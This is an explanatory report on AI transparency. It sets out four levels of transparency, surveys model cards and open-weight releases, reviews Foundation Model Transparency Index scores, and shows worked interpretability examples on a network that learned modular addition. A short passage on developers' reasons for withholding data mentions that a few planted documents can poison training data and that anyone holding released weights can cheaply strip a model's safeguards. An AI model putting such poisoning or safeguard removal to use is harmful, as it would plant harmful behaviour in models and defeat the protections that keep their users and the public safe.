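# Levels of transparency for AI systems: explaining trained models and publishing how they were designed

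## What can it mean for an AI system to be transparent?

The transparency of an artificial intelligence (AI) system is the degree to which people can see and understand its design, development and use. In *Whose Transparency is it Anyway?*, Smith, Chopra and colleagues (2026) call transparency the most widely cited principle in AI ethics, but find little agreement about what it means, for whom and in what contexts.

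Imagine a bank that buys a loan-scoring model from a software company. The model takes in facts about an applicant and returns a score, and the bank lends to people who score high enough. After the bank turns down a nurse with a steady salary, a member of parliament demands that the model "be transparent". The software company could publish how often the model's predictions are wrong, for which groups of people, and what tests it ran before the sale. It could describe what kind of model this is and which past loans went into building it. It could hand over the model's files. Or it could explain how the model computes a score from the facts about an applicant. The company could do any one of these well without doing the others.

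In Austria, a mobile phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet, and the case reached the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice of the European Union. According to the court's press release on the judgment, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), merely communicating an algorithm is not a sufficiently concise and intelligible explanation. The firm has to describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the customer can understand which personal data it used and how. Telling the customer how much different data would have changed the result might be enough.

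### Neurons, weights and training

The gap between describing a model and explaining it comes from how developers make neural networks, the kind of software behind almost all current AI. A neural network passes numbers through layers of small processing units called neurons. Each neuron takes in several numbers, multiplies each by another number, adds the results and a fixed offset, and uses the total to produce a single output. In one common design, the output is the total if it is positive and zero otherwise.

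Suppose a neuron in the loan model receives an applicant's income in tens of thousands of euros (4), debts in the same unit (3) and number of late payments in the past year (2). It multiplies them by 0.5, −0.4 and −0.6, giving 2, −1.2 and −1.2, which add up to −0.4. With an offset of zero, the total stays negative, so the neuron outputs 0. For someone with the same income and debts but no late payments, it outputs 0.8. The multipliers and offsets are the network's weights, or parameters. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines a weight as the strength of a connection between neurons, and notes that these neurons only loosely resemble those in a brain.

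The architecture is the fixed plan of how many layers there are, how many neurons each has, and what connects to what. If the loan model has three inputs, one layer of four neurons and a single output neuron, its architecture has 21 numbers to fill in, called parameters. Each of the four neurons needs three weights and an offset, which makes 16, and the output neuron needs four weights and an offset. *Generalization, Explainability and Limitation of Weight-Space Programming* (Sharifi-Zarchi and Bahmani, 2026) describes an architecture with *p* parameters, here 21, as defining a space ℝ<sup>*p*</sup>, in which every point θ is one network that computes one function *f*<sub>θ</sub>. Two banks could buy models with identical architectures and get opposite answers about the same nurse, because the 21 numbers differ.

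OpenAI's large language model GPT-3, from 2020, has 175 billion parameters, and Kimi K2, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in 2025, has a trillion, according to *Tracing the Data Trail* (Hohensinner, Mutlu and colleagues, 2026). Most leading models use some form of the transformer architecture, so an outsider learns little about a model from the name of its architecture alone.

Training sets these numbers. The developer starts from arbitrary values, runs examples through the network (past loans, for instance), and measures how far the predictions are from what happened. An algorithm then adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and the cycle repeats. For a large language model, training begins with pre-training on billions or trillions of examples, which according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds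 of thousands of specialised chips. Post-training follows, using narrower sets of examples and rewards for good outputs. The developer chooses the architecture, the data and the training method, and can document all of them, but does not choose the individual weights. The model can work well without anyone understanding those weights.

Training is no longer quite the only way to set a network's weights, because language models can now read, build and repair small networks by working directly on the numbers. Sharifi-Zarchi and Bahmani gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 1,461 problems of this sort. It solved 1,218 (83%), including all 448 in which the weights it received determined the answer. Of its 243 failures, 241 involved networks trained on data. All the networks were small, and developers of large models still rely on training.

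### Four levels and four audiences

The software company's four possible responses correspond to four levels of transparency. These levels are this report's own classification, and no law or standard uses them.

- Level 1, conduct reporting, covers what a system does and how its developer tests and manages it. System cards (the reports that developers publish alongside a new model), risk reports and incident reports belong here.
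- Level 2, design documentation, is a written account of a model's architecture, training method, data and computing resources.
- Level 3, released components, means the weights, code or training data themselves, available for others to inspect or run.
- Level 4, explanation of the learned computation, is an account, tested against the model, of how it turns inputs into outputs. The research field that seeks such accounts is interpretability.

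The words "tested against the model" exclude many so-called explanations. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, observes that an "explanation" is usually a second model meant to replicate most of the first one's behaviour. An example is the statement that people who have fallen behind on current credit are more likely to default on a new loan. That may well be true of borrowers, but only a test on the model can show whether its score depends on their having fallen behind.

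A model can also do well on tests and still be unsafe to use. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) retells the case of a model that predicted the risk of death from pneumonia and gave patients with asthma a lower risk than others. The pattern in the data was real, because doctors had treated asthma patients more aggressively and fewer of them died. A hospital that used the predictions to decide whom to treat first would have withdrawn the care that had kept those patients alive. The model's accuracy figures (Level 1) could still look excellent, and only someone who knew what the model had learned would see the problem.

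Some disclosures are hard to place in this scheme. Suppose the bank tells the nurse that she would have got the loan with €5,000 less debt. This is true and useful to her, and may be close to what the Court of Justice of the European Union had in mind. But anyone able to query the model could find it out without looking inside, so it is best classed as conduct reporting addressed to one person.

Who receives a disclosure is a separate matter from what it contains. Larsson, Haresamudram and colleagues (2023), in *Four Facets of AI Transparency*, ask to whom algorithms should be transparent, and cite a report for the European Parliament that distinguishes everyone, regulatory staff, third-party forensic examiners and researchers. A slightly different list suits AI developers better, because so many of them sell to other companies: the public, business customers, regulators and appointed auditors.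 Independent researchers count as the public unless somebody grants them more. For the loan model, the combinations might look like this:

| | Public | Business customer (the bank) | Regulator | Appointed auditor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1, conduct reporting | Error rates by age group on a website | Warning of a newly found fault | Confidential incident report | Complete test logs |
| Level 2, design documentation | Summary of the training data's origins | Enough detail on past borrowers to compare them with the bank's own | Full technical file, trade secrets included | Training records to check against the file |
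| Level 3, released components | Weights for anyone to download | Weights on the bank's own servers, under licence | – | Weights and data on a secure computer at the company |
| Level 4, explanation of the learned computation | Research paper on how the model weighs late payments | – | – | Auditor's own tests of the company's explanation |

Nothing rules out the empty cells.

How well transparency works depends on the audience. Smith and colleagues surveyed 250 users of generative AI, 94 people who build it and 56 policymakers between October 2025 and April 2026. The three groups wanted much the same things from transparency, especially accuracy and privacy. But only 28% of users said current practice reflects their needs very well, compared with 53% of builders and 49% of policymakers. The policymakers' figure is the least reliable because the researchers found most of them through personal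 networks.

### Why the levels are not a staircase

Developers often skip levels, so a developer that reaches Level 4 has not necessarily met Levels 1 to 3.

Many developers let anyone download a model's weights but keep the training data secret. A model with downloadable weights is called *open-weight*, whatever else is released with it. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), an analysis of open-weight AI, argues that the word "open" often overstates how much an outsider can see, since many releases leave out the training data or the full code. The weights do not make up for missing data because, as Hohensinner and colleagues explain, a model's parameters do not link back to the data that shaped them. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) argues for releasing weights and credits release with enabling outside audits and interpretability research, but it acknowledges that outsiders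 cannot repeat the training without the data and code. A few developers go further. *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* (2026) cites the Allen Institute for AI, an American non-profit, as one that releases powerful models in fully open form.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) scores companies on the information they make public. It gives a high score to Writer, which does not release its models' weights, and low scores to some companies that do.

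A release also does not guarantee that anyone can use what is released. *When Openness Fails* (2025) distinguishes the properties of a release from the actions it makes possible and from the effects people hope for. A licence may permit everyone to modify a model even though most individuals lack the computing power to do so. The nurse, with 21 numbers in a file, would face a milder version of the same problem.

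A system can also be transparent to some audiences and not others. If a company believes that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, the Court of Justice of the European Union requires it to give the allegedly protected information to the supervisory authority or court, which then decides how much the customer may see. A regulator can therefore have a full account of a system that remains closed to everyone else, and a complaint that "nobody knows" how a system works may be true only of the public.

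### Earlier ways of dividing the subject

Larsson and colleagues build on 2016 work by Jenna Burrell, who traced opacity to three sources. First, companies and states deliberately keep secrets. Second, many people lack the technical skill to read what they receive. Third, machine learning produces mathematical procedures that do not match the way people interpret meaning, so even an expert with every file may not understand them. Disclosure removes the secrecy, and education or a better-equipped audience can help with the lack of skill. None of these removes the mismatch, which is the reason for treating Level 4 as a research problem.

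Rudin uses "black box" for a function that is either too complicated for any human to comprehend or kept proprietary by its owner. Credit scoring shows how different these are. FICO, an American credit-scoring company, says in a technical report that it uses logistic regression, a comparatively simple method based on weighted sums, and cites interpretability as a reason. Such a score can still be a black box to borrowers if the company withholds the weights. One argument for withholding them is that borrowers could otherwise learn to raise their scores without becoming better able to repay. Lipton gives an example with FICO scores, which borrowers can raise by asking for higher credit limits and spending no more than before, since this improves their debt ratio.

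Authors also use the word "transparency" for nearly opposite things, so two officials who agree that AI must be transparent may want very different things. Mittelstadt, in *Interpretability and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence*, reserves the word for questions about how people designed, tested and govern a system (roughly Levels 1 and 2), and uses "interpretability" for how the model functions and why it gave a particular output (roughly Level 4). Lipton uses "transparency" to mean understanding the mechanism by which a model works. Smith and colleagues list model cards, short documents that describe a model, among the tools of explainability, though this report would class them as conduct reporting or design documentation.

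Lipton divides the understanding of mechanism into three forms of transparency. A model is *simulatable* if a person can take an input and the parameters and work through every calculation to the prediction in reasonable time. The 21-number loan model easily meets this test, but a linear model with enough inputs or a deep enough decision tree does not, so choosing a simple type of model does not guarantee simulatability. *Decomposability* requires every input, parameter and calculation to have an intuitive meaning. Even then, the meaning can be fragile. For example, the weight that connects vaccination with flu risk may be positive or negative, depending on whether the model also takes account of old age or weak immunity. *Algorithmic transparency* concerns the training procedure. Mathematicians can prove that training a linear model converges on a unique solution, but they have no such general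 guarantee for deep networks. Lipton treats post-hoc explanation separately, because it draws useful information from a trained model without necessarily showing how the model works, for instance by pointing to a similar past case. Lipton remarks that humans have none of the three forms of transparency, though they can explain their decisions afterwards.

In *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, the philosopher Kathleen Creel (2020) sets secrecy aside and asks what even skilled users with full access can fail to know. *Functional* transparency is knowledge of the algorithm, the rule by which the whole system turns inputs into outputs. *Structural* transparency is knowledge of how the code carries out that rule. *Run* transparency is knowledge of what happened on one occasion, with particular hardware and data. Creel argues that each can exist without the others. In the nurse's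 case, the rule might be sensible and the code correct, but a clerk might have entered her monthly salary where the model expected a yearly one. Only a record of that run would reveal the mistake. One of Creel's own examples is that cosmic rays flip bits in telescopes carried by balloons and corrupt their data, which nobody could discover by reading the program.

Creel notes in a footnote that a machine-learning system, such as a neural network, contains at least two algorithms, one that guides the learning and one that results from it, and that people looking for functional transparency may want to understand either one. Design documentation can describe the first, and Level 4 covers explanations of the second.

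Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler (2026) draw a similar distinction in *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics*. They discuss mechanistic interpretability, the analysis of a model's computations in terms of basic mathematical processes, algorithms or circuits. They also list four other considerations: whether anyone can query the model, whether its developer has released the parameters and code, whether documents describe the training, and whether someone could train the model again. They call these "axes orthogonal to mechanistic interpretability", meaning that a developer can change one without changing another. They still think that a full understanding of a model's structure draws on all of these axes, and that nobody can interpret a model they cannot access, however simple its mechanism. An outsider who wants to explain what the loan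 model computes will usually have to persuade the software company to share the weights first.

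## What does design documentation contain, and how much of it do developers publish?

Since developers make the design choices themselves, they can write all of them down. For a large language model, a complete record would include:

- the architecture, including the size of each layer
- the data: which sources, how much from each, and how the developer filtered them
- the stages of training, the aim of each stage, and any other models the developer used along the way, for example to generate training text
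- the computing resources: the type and number of chips, how long they ran and how many calculations they did
- the code and prompts for the developer's tests, so that others can repeat them (strictly a released component, Level 3)

How developers filter training data affects what a model learns. *What Carries Forward?* (Islam and Zaman, 2026) cites experiments in which removing duplicate texts made models less likely to repeat memorised passages. It also cites an audit of C4, a large collection of web text, which found that the filters had disproportionately removed text associated with minorities. Someone who knows only that a developer used "web data" would have no reason to suspect either effect.

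To interpret test results, readers also need to know how much the training data overlaps with the test questions. A model can score well on questions it has already seen without being able to answer new ones. None of the 13 companies in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* adequately disclosed this overlap.

### Model cards, datasheets and technical reports

In 2019, researchers at Google proposed the model card, with standard headings such as "Intended Use" and "Ethical Considerations". Model cards became popular after Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, adopted them. A datasheet is a similar document for a dataset. It records why and how the data were collected, what they contain and what they are suitable for. The OSAI Index, which compares how open AI releases are, includes whether a datasheet exists among its criteria. A technical report is longer, takes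 the form of a research paper, and is usually where developers describe the architecture and training method.

Model cards can omit information that their headings are meant to cover. *Model Cards Revisited* (Puhlfürß, Butzke and Maalej, 2025) compared ten model cards with 26 ethical guidelines and three documentation frameworks. The cards consistently covered training, data and test results, but they rarely explained security or privacy measures, and they neglected fairness and explainability. The researchers picked five of the ten from cards that earlier studies had praised, so a typical card may well be worse. The Transparency Index team applied a stricter test to large companies and found that many of their model cards and technical reports lack basic facts such as the model's size.

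OpenAI's documentation has moved from Level 2 towards Level 1. Afridi, Ullah and colleagues (2026) note in *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* that the GPT-3 paper gave the number of parameters and the amount of text the model could take in at once (2,048 tokens, which are words or pieces of words). For GPT-4o and GPT-5, OpenAI published system cards that concentrate on safety and deployment. GPT-5's design is also harder to summarise, because OpenAI presents it as a system containing a fast model, a slower reasoning model and a router that chooses between them. The architecture of one of these parts would not describe the whole system.

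### A worked example: counting the parameters of Llama 3.1 8B

An architecture is the easiest part of the record to write down. The published settings for Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight language model that Meta released in 2024, fit into one sentence: 32 layers, a width of 4,096, a feed-forward width of 14,336, eight key-value heads of size 128, a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, and separate input and output embeddings.

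These settings are enough to calculate the exact number of parameters. The input embedding is a table that gives each token in the vocabulary its own list of 4,096 numbers. These lists pass through 32 layers, each with two main parts. The first part, attention, combines information from different positions in the text using four grids of weights. The grids for "queries" and for the output are 4,096 by 4,096, while those for "keys" and "values" are 4,096 by 1,024 because they have only eight heads of size 128. The second part, the feed-forward part, processes each position separately using three grids of 4,096 by 14,336. Each layer also has two lists of 4,096 weights that rescale the numbers passing through, and there is one more such list after the last layer. The output embedding turns the result into a score for every token that could come next. Unlike the loan model, Llama has no offsets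 in its layers.

| Part | Calculation | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Input embedding | 128,256 × 4,096 | 525,336,576 |
| Attention, one layer | 2 × 4,096 × 4,096 + 2 × 4,096 × 1,024 | 41,943,040 |
| Feed-forward, one layer | 3 × 4,096 × 14,336 | 176,160,768 |
| Rescaling, one layer | 2 × 4,096 | 8,192 |
| All 32 layers | 32 × 218,112,000 | 6,979,584,000 |
| Final rescaling | 4,096 | 4,096 |
| Output embedding | 128,256 × 4,096 | 525,336,576 |
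| **Total** | | **8,030,261,248** |

The total is about 8.03 billion, hence the "8B" in the name. Half a page of settings fixes how many numbers the model contains, but none of their values. At two bytes each, the numbers take up 16 gigabytes. Meta published two quite different models with exactly these settings. The base version continues whatever text it receives, while the other was trained further to follow instructions.

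The settings are still useful because an engineer can work out from them how much memory the model needs and roughly what it costs to run. A developer that releases weights also has little choice about publishing the settings, since nobody could run the model without knowing how the weights fit together, but it can keep its training data secret much more easily.

### What a fully open release adds

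Apertus is a language model from two Swiss universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS). According to EPFL's *Apertus*, the first version came with documentation and source code for the training process and datasets, the final weights, and checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved partway through training. Researchers can use checkpoints to study when a model acquired an ability, which they can't learn from the final weights alone. The licence allows commercial use. On July 24, 2026, CSCS (2026) announced Apertus 1.5, again with access to the data, code and development process.

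The best-known American counterpart is OLMo, from the Allen Institute for AI. Islam and Zaman audited 41 releases from 17 model families, including OLMo 3 and the first Apertus, against 24 criteria for documenting pre-training taken from the Transparency Index. OLMo 3 met 17 criteria and Apertus met 15. The 14 fully open releases met 16.07 on average, compared with 5.19 for the 27 open-weight releases, and the lowest fully open score (14) was higher than the best open-weight score (10). The gap is partly circular, because access to data and code earned points and also determined which group a release belonged to.

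The open-weight developers' low scores came mainly from items other than the architecture and the amount of data. Developers gave the size of the training data for 23 of the 27 open-weight releases, but they sufficiently explained how they acquired it for only five and provided the training code for none. All 14 fully open releases included the training code, but none stated what share of the text was in each language, which two open-weight releases did. This omission matters less for fully open releases, because anyone with the data can measure these shares, while users of an open-weight model have to rely on what its developer disclosed.

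Newer models in a family are not always better documented than older ones. OLMo 2 and OLMo 3 have the same total score, but with OLMo 3 the institute gained points for describing web crawling, subject areas and hardware, and lost points for the amount of computing, the provider of the computers and the other models involved. Meta named the data sources for the first Llama and gave the proportions of each. For Llama 3.1, it explained the processing in more detail but no longer gave this breakdown. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, scored 6 points for its early models and 3 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Islam and Zaman made 24 comparisons between successive releases and found that the score fell in 11, rose in six and stayed the same in seven. Some scores may have fallen because developers kept the same practices without saying so, since the researchers credited older documents only if the developer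 had stated that they still applied.

Even a fully open release does not let users confirm that the weights came from the published data and code. *Can Open Be Too Open?* (Zingg, Tramèr and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with open-source software, where anyone can easily build a program from the published code and compare it with the one they downloaded. Training a large model twice with current methods gives different weights, even with the same data and code, and few organisations could afford to repeat the training anyway. Users can partially retrain a model as an approximate check, and researchers have made exact verification work for models with about a billion parameters. It is therefore safest to read EPFL's promise of "full reproducibility" of the training process as meaning that others can follow the same recipe, without necessarily getting the same 70 billion weights. A fully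 open recipe can also have gaps, because developers often include text generated by another company's closed model in the training data.

### What counts as open-source AI

The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, published an Open Source AI Definition in 2024. It requires that people be free to use, study, modify and share the system for any purpose. To make that possible, the developer must release the weights, the complete code for training and running the system, and enough information about the data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. The developer may withhold data that it cannot legally share if it describes the data well enough to meet this requirement. The definition has no intermediate levels for releases that meet only some of the requirements.

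Zingg and colleagues consider this too loose. They call data open only if the developer publishes all or a large part of the data, or a list of sources precise enough to reconstruct most of the collection. Such lists are a weaker form of release because the files they point to can disappear, as happened with a collection of books in the RedPajama dataset. But requiring every file would exclude developers who use medical records or licensed newspapers, even if they documented that data thoroughly.

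In the same year, researchers connected with the Linux Foundation proposed the Model Openness Framework, which has three classes rather than a single pass mark. Each class includes the requirements of the one before, and all three require open licences. Class III ("Open Model") requires developers to release the architecture, the final weights and documents such as a model card and a technical report. Class II ("Open Tooling") adds the code for training, running and testing the model. Class I ("Open Science") also requires the training data.

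Many companies use "open source" for models that would not meet the Open Source AI Definition. Meta has called Llama open source, although the licence requires companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask Meta for permission. Critics call this "open washing", and the Open Source Initiative subtitled its page on open weights "Not quite what you've been told". In Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), none of sixteen notable open releases came with the data recipe that the initiative's AI definition requires. The ten points printed beside this result come from the older software definition, which does not mention training data, but the result makes sense under the AI definition. Some fully open models do exist, such as the one from the Swiss consortium, which Mozilla praises for releasing weights, data and training code.

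The complaint is more about the label "open source" than about releasing only the weights. People who download open weights can run and adapt the model on their own computers, and the developer cannot take it away. This may be all the openness a company needs if it wants a cheap and dependable model. But the label leads people to expect the rest of the record as well. It also has legal value, because European law relaxes some documentation duties for open-source models.

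### How much companies publish

Unlike Islam and Zaman's study, which covered only models with downloadable weights, the Transparency Index includes closed models. Researchers from Stanford and three other American universities scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators. Of these, 34 cover the resources that went into the model, 30 cover the model itself and its release, and 36 cover how people use it and what the company does about problems. The total score therefore measures general openness, and design documentation accounts for well under half of it.

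The researchers asked 23 companies for reports on their flagship models. Seven agreed, and the researchers compiled reports on six others from public sources. Two people independently scored every indicator and agreed in 89.4% of cases. The companies could then object or disclose more, which raised their scores by almost ten points on average.

IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. The percentages below are the share of points each company earned on four topics closely related to design documentation.

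| Company | Weights of flagship model | Total (of 100) | How it acquired data | Properties of the data | Computing | Basic model information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | open | 95 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Writer | closed | 72 | 58% | 40% | 100% | 75% |
| AI21 Labs | open | 66 | 92% | 0% | 22% | 75% |
| Anthropic | closed | 46 | 25% | 0% | 0% | 25% |
| Google | closed | 41 | 33% | 0% | 11% | 0% |
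| Amazon | closed | 39 | 17% | 0% | 11% | 0% |
| OpenAI | closed | 35 | 8% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| DeepSeek | open | 32 | 17% | 20% | 44% | 75% |
| Meta | open | 31 | 33% | 20% | 22% | 75% |
| Alibaba | open | 26 | 17% | 20% | 11% | 75% |
| Mistral | closed | 18 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Midjourney | closed | 14 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| xAI | closed | 14 | 0% | 0% | 11% | 0% |

The five open-weight developers split into two groups. IBM and AI21 Labs average 81, while DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, whose models are much better known, average 30. The eight companies with closed models average about 35, so those three disclosed slightly less overall than their closed competitors. They scored much higher than those competitors on basic model information, as expected, since they have to publish the architecture along with the weights.

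The average score across all companies fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41 in 2025. The researchers changed most of the indicators between the two years, so the drop alone does not show that companies became far more secretive. They kept only nine indicators unchanged, wrote 55 new ones, and derived the other 36 from old ones, making several stricter. For example, a company could previously earn a point with any clear description of several capabilities, but now has to list the ones it specifically trained the model for.

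The set of companies also changed. The four that the team scored for the first time (Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI) average just 21.5. The nine companies in both editions fell by an average of only five or six points, based on the published changes, though Mistral lost 37 and IBM gained 31. Of the companies the team approached, 30% agreed to submit reports, down from 74% the year before, according to Stanford CRFM's summary of the results, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). This probably lowered the scores too, because a company that writes its own report can reveal things it has published nowhere else.

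Some of the decline was certainly real. In 2024, AI21 Labs disclosed that it had trained its model on 1.2 trillion tokens, and OpenAI disclosed that it used Microsoft's computers. In 2025, neither company disclosed the same information about its newer model. Meta still named the type of chip it used but no longer said how many it used.

No 2026 edition had appeared by early December 2026, so the scores describe models that their developers have since replaced, such as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 4. The scores also date from before a European requirement to summarise training data could have had much effect.

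In *MÖVE* (Dalerci, Michael and colleagues, 2026), researchers at Bundesdruckerei, the German federal printing company, evaluated 39 language models for use in public administration, with transparency as one of several criteria. The models averaged 26.9 of 42 transparency points, and the 70-billion-parameter Apertus came first with 38. Developers had documented 97.0% of what the researchers looked for on architecture and model properties, but only 48.4% on training and data. The 97.0% is much higher than the Transparency Index would suggest, but the two teams used different questions and models, so the gap is not evidence that companies have become more open since 2025. Both teams found that, for models with public weights, it is harder to learn about the data than the architecture.

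### Why developers withhold the rest

Companies most often cite competition when they withhold information. For 27 of the 100 indicators, Anthropic replied that the information was proprietary and that it was protecting "competitive advantages and intellectual property". Google said that disclosing the amount of computing, together with the number of parameters and a summary of the data, could help competitors and attackers work out its approach.

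Google has a point, because these numbers are linked. As a rule of thumb, training takes about six calculations per parameter for every token, so a competitor who knows two of the numbers can estimate the third. AI21 Labs had disclosed 6 × 10<sup>23</sup> calculations and 1.2 × 10<sup>12</sup> tokens in 2024. Dividing the calculations by six times the tokens gives roughly 83 billion parameters, though this estimate could be well off, for instance if the model was trained on some of the text more than once. The link between the numbers is a reason for Google to publish only one of the three, but a weaker reason to publish none, as it did.

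IBM earned every available point for describing the resources used to build its model. It reported that Granite 3 8B cost about $10 million, including $4 million for processing data and $2 million for the final pre-training run. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* attributes differences in disclosure mainly to companies' own choices, since IBM and OpenAI work in the same industry. But IBM sells to businesses that want assurances about what they are buying, and the details of how a small model was built are worth less to a competitor than those of a leading one. IBM's example shows that a company can publish the whole record and stay in business, but not how much the same disclosure would hurt OpenAI's business. One company that declined to take part in the index argued that such transparency is inappropriate for firms that serve enterprises, which is hard to believe because the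 three highest scorers all serve them.

Copyright is probably a stronger motive for hiding data, although companies have less reason to say so. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle one copyright case. If a developer publishes its training data, authors can search it for their books, and Zingg and colleagues note that it is harder to prove what a model was trained on when the data is closed. They also report that legal uncertainty has already reduced the amount of open training data. Although the legal risk explains the secrecy well, it is a poor justification, since the developer benefits partly because people with valid claims cannot find out that they have them. The risk of lawsuits also gives developers no reason to hide how many chips or how much energy they used. It doesn't explain why only IBM named the sources of its licensed data either, since developers have permission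 to use such data. Some contracts may require confidentiality, but the index generally gives a company the point if it explains that a contract prevents disclosure.

A developer can avoid much of the legal risk by using only data it is allowed to publish, and the Apertus team says it took Swiss copyright and data protection law into account. This restriction may result in a weaker model. Zingg and colleagues cite evidence that high-quality proprietary data improve performance, and the owners of such data are unlikely to let a developer publish them.

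Google argues that naming data sources would harm security by helping people poison the data, which means planting text that teaches a model harmful behaviour. The danger is real, since a few planted documents are often enough and it would help an attacker to know which websites a developer collects. Zingg and colleagues agree that knowledge of the data and training process can help attackers, but they consider access to the weights especially useful, since anyone who has them can cheaply remove a model's safeguards. Security is therefore a weaker reason for a developer to withhold data if it has already released the weights. The risk also depends on how much detail a developer publishes. Eight of the 13 companies, including Google and Anthropic, described how they protect their weights from theft in enough detail to earn a point in the index, and its researchers think that this reduces security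 little or not at all.

None of the justifications reproduced in the index mentions the people who write and label training data, although the indicators cover these workers' pay, location and legal protections, and the instructions they receive. Publishing the workers' own texts can raise ethical problems, but a company could give pay rates and countries without identifying anyone. Companies more often use the work of compiling the documentation as an excuse. One told the researchers that its team was too busy to prepare a report, and answering 100 questions in four weeks is a burden for a small firm. But that burden cannot explain why a developer leaves out the size of its training data, which it had to know to plan the training.

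## Why does a full account of the design not explain the trained model?

In ordinary software, a programmer writes the procedure that runs. Suppose a bank's old scoring program took off 50 points for every late payment. Somebody typed that rule, and an auditor with the source code could find the line. The developer of a neural network writes only the training program, and at its core is a short rule for adjusting each weight:

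new weight = old weight − η × slope

The slope measures how fast the network's error would grow if that weight increased, and η, the learning rate, is a small number that the developer picks. Nothing in the rule concerns loans, and with other data the same code could train a network to recognise birdsong. Nobody wrote the procedure for scoring applicants, which ends up in the weights through training.

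*Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) repeats a comparison by the interpretability researcher Chris Olah, who likens interpreting a network to reverse-engineering a compiled program (one that a computer has translated from readable source code into machine instructions). Interpreting a network is harder than this suggests, because a compiled program once had source code, which a network never did, and the program's author may still be around to answer questions. Even when a conventional program is baffling because it runs to millions of lines and the people who wrote it have left, a reader can see what a single line does, while a single weight of 0.37 means nothing on its own.

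The full recipe (code, data and starting weights) determines the final weights, at least when the training is exactly repeatable, as it is for small networks. But the practical way to find out what a recipe produces is to run it, which gives you a second copy of the same unexplained network.

### A network that learned to add

Modular addition works like a clock, where five hours after 10 o'clock is 3 o'clock because the count starts again after 12. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers to add modulo 113, where the numbers run from 0 to 112. The design of their main network can be described in two sentences. It is a one-layer transformer with embeddings of 128 numbers, four attention heads of size 32 and a feed-forward part with 512 neurons. It trained for 40,000 passes over 30% of the 12,769 possible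 pairs, using the AdamW algorithm with a learning rate of 0.001 and a weight decay of 1 (a steady pull on all weights towards zero).

An engineer could rebuild the experiment from this description and would know that the correct answer to 100 + 20 is 7, but would not know how the network gets that answer. It might look the answer up in a memorised table, or add the numbers and subtract 113 if the total is 113 or more.

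Early in training, the network memorised the training pairs, answering all of them correctly but doing badly on the others. It got nearly all the other pairs right only after about 10,000 passes, a delayed improvement that researchers call *grokking*. So even for one network, how it adds depends on when training stopped.

The procedure it ended up with uses trigonometry:

1. The network turns each number *a* into a point on a circle, with coordinates cos(2πka/p) and sin(2πka/p). Here *p* is 113, and the frequency *k* is how many times the numbers from 0 to 112 go round the circle.
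2. It combines the points for *a* and *b* into the point for *a + b*, using identities from school trigonometry such as cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y.
3. It gives every possible answer *c* a score and outputs the answer with the highest one. The score is the sum, over several frequencies *k*, of cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p).

A cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when the angle is a whole number of turns. When *p* is prime, as here, that happens only for the correct *c*. A smaller case is easy to check by hand. With p = 5, a single frequency k = 1, a = 3 and b = 4, each step round the circle is 72°:

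| Possible answer *c* | a + b − c | Angle, less whole turns | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 | 144° | −0.81 |
| 1 | 6 | 72° | 0.31 |
| **2** | **5** | **0°** | **1** |
| 3 | 4 | 288° | 0.31 |
| 4 | 3 | 216° | −0.81 |

The answer 2 wins, and 3 + 4 is indeed 2 modulo 5.

One frequency is enough for p = 5 but risky for p = 113. With k = 1 alone, the correct answer would score 1 and its neighbours 0.998, so a little noise could change the result. The network used five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). If all five counted equally, the correct answer would score 5 and the highest-scoring wrong answer about 2.6.

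Nanda and colleagues found this procedure by studying the weights. They applied a Fourier transform, which splits a pattern into waves, and saw that the embeddings were significantly large at only six of 56 frequencies, five of which mattered later in the network. Their interventions are the best evidence that they had understood the procedure. Removing the five frequencies left the network doing no better than chance, while removing the other 95% of frequencies slightly improved its performance. When they replaced the network's scores with a fitted version of the formula, the error on unseen pairs fell from 2.4 × 10<sup>−7</sup> to 4.7 × 10<sup>−8</sup>.

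This is Level 4 transparency for a network with more than 200,000 weights that does a single sum. The researchers also knew the correct answers and had the right mathematics available. Researchers studying a language model have neither advantage, and its neurons may be harder to interpret because networks seem to store more concepts than they have neurons.

### Do similar designs lead to the same procedure?

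Later in 2023, Zhong, Liu and colleagues reported in *The Clock and the Pizza* that similar networks sometimes add in another way. They named the procedure described above "the Clock" because it adds angles as the hand of a clock does. In the other procedure, "the Pizza", the network takes the midpoint between the two numbers' positions on the circle and finds which slice of the disc contains it. Each answer's score is the Clock's score multiplied by |cos(πk(a − b)/p)|, which depends on how far apart the two numbers are.

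For 3 + 4 modulo 5, this factor is 0.81. The winning score falls from 1 to 0.81, the others shrink in proportion, and the answer is still 2. A user who sees only the answers cannot tell the two procedures apart. But with a single circle, the Pizza cannot distinguish some pairs of numbers. On a 12-hour clock, the midpoint of 1 and 7 and the midpoint of 2 and 8 are both the centre of the circle, although the sums differ. Networks reduce this problem by using several circles. One of the Pizza networks was right 32.8% of the time with one circle and 91.4% with three.

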